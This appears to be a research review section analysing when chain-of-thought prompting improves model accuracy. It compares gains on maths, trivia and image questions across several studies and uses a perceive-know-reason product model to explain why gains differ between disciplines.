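For many models and datasets, writing a plan and answering immediately produced less than half of the gain from chain-of-thought. To get the full gain, models also had to work through the plan, and external programs did better still in most cases. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought mainly helps models execute calculations, but that a proper solver does this more reliably.

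With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o solved 95.8% of a set of maths problems but only 60.3% of the same problems with larger numbers. Larger numbers don't change the plan for solving a problem, so arithmetic errors probably caused most of the drop, although GPT-4o may also have seen the original problems in training.

These gains show that weak reasoning limited the direct answers, since a wrong calculation is a reasoning error. But the weakness is narrow, because it lies more in calculating without written steps than in knowing what to calculate. The gains also don't show what limits a model once it writes out its steps. GPT-4o still got 43% of the Business questions wrong with chain-of-thought, and it could have misread the tables, not known the terms or reasoned badly.

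### What reasoning models change

Sprague and colleagues left out models that take images and models trained to write chains of thought. Later tests of reasoning models still show the largest gains on reasoning-heavy tasks, but several also show substantial gains on knowledge tasks.

*GIM* (2026) measured how much models improved between a low and a high thinking setting, on an ability scale that accounts for question difficulty. Models gained 0.67 to 0.81 units on questions labelled as planning, puzzles or other kinds of reasoning, and 0.33 to 0.37 on those labelled geography, chemistry, biology, science or web search. The gain on knowledge questions was thus about half the gain on reasoning questions, whereas Sprague and colleagues had found almost no gain outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic. The two results are not directly comparable, because GIM's questions deliberately combine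 several abilities, so a geography question may also require reasoning.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* compares trivia with competition maths. It tests three open reasoning models without reasoning, with their usual reasoning, and with an added instruction to "think step-by-step". It tests GPT-5.2 only in the last two conditions.

| Accuracy (%) | Trivia, no reasoning | Trivia, reasoning | Trivia, reasoning and cue | Maths, no reasoning | Maths, reasoning | Maths, reasoning and cue |
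|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 | 25.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 71.6 | 85.8 | 84.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 65.5 | 64.9 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.8 | 91.5 | – | 90.4 | 91.6 |

Reasoning added 55 points in maths and 15 in trivia for GPT-OSS-20B, but about 14 points in each for Olmo. The measured maths gains for the two smaller models are probably too low, because the prompt didn't stop a model from working through the problem in its answer. A small model that answered competition problems without working through them would be unlikely to get 66% or 72% of them right.

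The cue to think step by step raised recall by 0.8 points on average, across the trivia questions and a second set of real search queries. In maths, it lowered the scores of all three open models by half a point to one point. The paper concludes that these models already reason as well as they can on maths, because their developers trained them on it, but don't do so when they recall facts. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this conclusion, because the cue raised its maths score by 1.2 points and its trivia score by 0.7, both statistically significant changes.

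More thinking doesn't help on every task. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark with 72 domains in which thinking brings little or no benefit, including simple factual retrieval and general knowledge. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same series on questions about what other people believe. The reasoning models did better on one test, worse in every pairing on another, and worse in most pairings on a third.

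Chain-of-thought adds little even on symbolic tasks when a model can already do them without it. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's accuracy on four text-manipulation tasks that the model already did almost perfectly, and it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on a palindrome task. According to the paper, a chain of thought makes the format of the answer vary, and when accuracy is already high, this lowers it more than the extra steps raise it.

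### Steps that help recall

Reasoning improves trivia scores, which is surprising because most trivia questions involve no derivation. To find out why, Gekhman and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, on 2,000 factual questions from two sets. Reasoning raised the chance of at least one correct answer at every number of attempts from one to 100. In the first set, 90% of the questions require only one fact, and the more complex questions showed no sign of benefiting more than these simple ones. There were few complex questions, but the result suggests that the gain came mainly from better recall.

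One experiment tested whether the content of the steps matters by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. First-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit came from the length of the text and not just from being in reasoning mode. On the first set, accuracy improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

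The model can apparently use the extra passes to keep computing, even when the text is meaningless. With ordinary reasoning, its accuracy was 27.9% on one set and 56.9% on the other, so the filler produced about 77% and 87% of the first-attempt gain, respectively. Gekhman and colleagues still attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to the content of the chains, but they base this on success over many attempts rather than on the first.

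Their second experiment tested that content. They extracted the facts that the model had mentioned in its chain of thought, removed any that gave away the answer, and had the model answer again with only this list. It did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong man without reasoning, the seventh king with filler, and the right one with the facts from its own chain about the earlier kings. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming, because related facts make the missing one easier to recall. In this example, however, the list also reduces the question to the easier one of who came after the ninth king, so recall and reasoning are hard to separate.

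Writing down facts can also mislead a model, because the facts may be false. On the first set, 41.4% of the chains whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of the difference. But among chains for the same question, those with false facts still led to a correct answer less often.

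Training can improve a model's recall without visibly improving its reasoning steps. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct trivia answers, and its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its chains of thought became only slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and it often gave the right answer earlier instead of reasoning more. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling".

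These experiments used text questions, but there is similar evidence for images. Venhoff and colleagues found that most multimodal models recalled more about a pictured subject when they named it first. Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models they tested had stored but couldn't otherwise recall. In the product model, better recall raises the success rate of the knowing stage and leaves reasoning unchanged. If CoT helps a model answer an art history question, the model may therefore have had trouble recalling a fact rather than reasoning.

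### Steps that draw the model away from the image

*Look Light, Think Heavy* suggests that long chains of thought may make a model neglect the picture. The study divided each chain into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to mark where the model reconsidered something. Remarks such as "let me double-check the image" counted as visual reflection, and doubts about the reasoning counted as verbal reflection. Reasoning models did more of both than ordinary models. Verbal reflection rose towards the middle of the chain and then fell, while visual reflection declined steadily from the start.

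They also measured attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. As Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, wrote its chain of thought, it gave more and more weight to its own text and less to the image.

Neither result proves that the model neglects the image. A model that has read a diagram correctly needs it less later. Attention to the image would also fall if the model spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. If an image takes up 1,000 tokens and the question 100, the image makes up 83% of the tokens so far after 100 tokens of reasoning, and 24% after 3,000. The paper's conclusion requires attention to fall faster than this.

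One of its examples does show how a model can go wrong while reasoning in text. A hexagon contains the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9 and a question mark. The answer is 3, which completes three pairs that each add up to ten. GPT-4o answered correctly without chain-of-thought, though it could have guessed from the four options. With chain-of-thought, it paired the numbers differently, tried sums and averages, wrote that the missing number must be 6, and finally answered 8. It reconsidered its arithmetic several times, but in the printed excerpt it never checked the picture again to see which numbers belong together.

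The scores offer some indirect support. Chain-of-thought lowered accuracy on counting and locating objects, which require close looking but little calculation. In the study by Ding and colleagues, it removed 52% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on written geometry problems, but only 40% when the same problems came with diagrams. In *GIM*, the first increase in thinking helped somewhat more on text questions than on images or PDFs, though the text questions lean towards logic and calculation.

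Chain-of-thought can also help a model use images. On questions about several images, models tend to describe each one and then reason from the descriptions, which is probably why chain-of-thought helps there. Being able to refer back to a description helps when it contains everything the question requires, but if the model overlooked two of nine objects, the description will leave them out too.

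### How the weakest stage affects the gain

The same steps can produce very different gains in two disciplines because the other stages differ. In the product model, if steps improve only reasoning, the gain is

CoT gain = s × k × (increase in r)

Suppose a model's accuracy is the product of how often it perceives correctly, has the necessary knowledge, and reasons correctly. In one discipline, these rates are 80%, 90% and 50%. If chain-of-thought raises the reasoning rate to 80%, accuracy rises by 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 22 percentage points. In another discipline, the model perceives equally well, but it has the necessary knowledge only 60% of the time and already reasons correctly 90% of the time. Raising the reasoning rate to 99% removes nine tenths of the reasoning errors, but accuracy rises by only 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.09, or about 4 percentage points.

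The first discipline could be engineering, which involves long calculations, and the second could be art history. The table adds two invented cases in which the reasoning steps affect recall or perception.

| What the steps change | Seeing | Knowing | Reasoning | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, where it was weak | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 36.0 → 57.6 | 21.6 |
| Reasoning, where it was strong | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 → 0.99 | 43.2 → 47.5 | 4.3 |
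| Recall only | 0.8 | 0.6 → 0.75 | 0.9 | 43.2 → 54.0 | 10.8 |
| Better reasoning, worse seeing | 0.8 → 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 57.6 → 56.7 | −0.9 |

In the third row, chain-of-thought adds nearly 11 points even though reasoning was already the strongest stage and didn't improve. In the last row, it improves the model's reasoning but also makes the model misread more images, so the gain is slightly negative. Someone who saw only the gains would misjudge the model in both cases.

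A model with weak reasoning can also gain little from chain-of-thought if it lacks the perception or knowledge that most questions require. If it sees and knows enough to answer only 20% of the questions, raising its reasoning success rate on those questions from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 6 points. This may partly explain why LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained only 2.3 points in Tech and Engineering on MMMU-Pro, while GPT-4o gained 14.5. LLaVA may have misread the diagrams or lacked the formulas, so its small gain doesn't show that it reasoned well without steps.

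The product model therefore explains how gains can differ between disciplines, but it doesn't show which stage is weak in any of them, because many combinations of the three rates produce the same gain. Repair tests can narrow down the combinations. For example, if missing facts limit the CoT gain in art history, supplying the facts should increase it, provided that the questions also require some reasoning.

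### Do steps help or hurt on knowledge questions?

Two studies of image questions disagree about whether chain-of-thought helps with knowledge questions. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, it lowered average accuracy on them by 3.3 points. Venhoff and colleagues found that it improved recall about subjects shown in pictures in 13 of 14 models, with an average gain of 7.8 points across all 14. When the question named the subject instead of showing it, the average gain was 3.9 points. So about half of the gain with pictures also appears without them and probably comes from easier recall, while the other half is specific to pictures.

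The two studies' sets of models seem to differ too little to explain the conflict. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the tests by Venhoff and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points with pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 7.

Another possible reason is that Venhoff and colleagues discarded every question whose subject the model couldn't identify. If a model names the wrong subject, its chain of thought begins with a false fact, so the later steps are unlikely to help. But this alone probably can't reverse the result. Suppose a model recognises the subject in 60% of the pictures and gains 7.8 points on those questions. For its overall score to fall by 3.3 points, chain of thought would have to lower its score on the other 40% by 20 points, which seems too much.

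The prompts probably matter more. Venhoff and colleagues' prompt makes a model write down the subject's name and related facts, which is what helped in the recall experiments. With the more general prompt in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, a model could go through the options one by one without recalling anything new.

The type of question is probably the main reason. Venhoff and colleagues asked open questions about particular subjects, while *Look Light, Think Heavy* used multiple-choice questions about common sense and general knowledge. In its tennis example, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked John McEnroe both with and without reasoning steps. Calderon and colleagues found that models can often recognise a fact among options even when they can't produce it, so reasoning steps have less to add when the answer is one of the options.

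Text-only models show the same pattern on questions of this type, which suggests that the images are not the cause. Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought lowered the scores of nine of the 14 models they tested on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense without pictures. The average change was −1.3 points.

The college exam questions with images in MMMU-Pro resemble both tests, since most offer options but many require facts as specific as those Venhoff and colleagues asked about. Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score by only about 2 points in the arts and humanities, compared with 6 points on the open questions about pictures. The ten options may account for some of the difference, since a model that half remembers a fact can often recognize it among the options without writing anything first.
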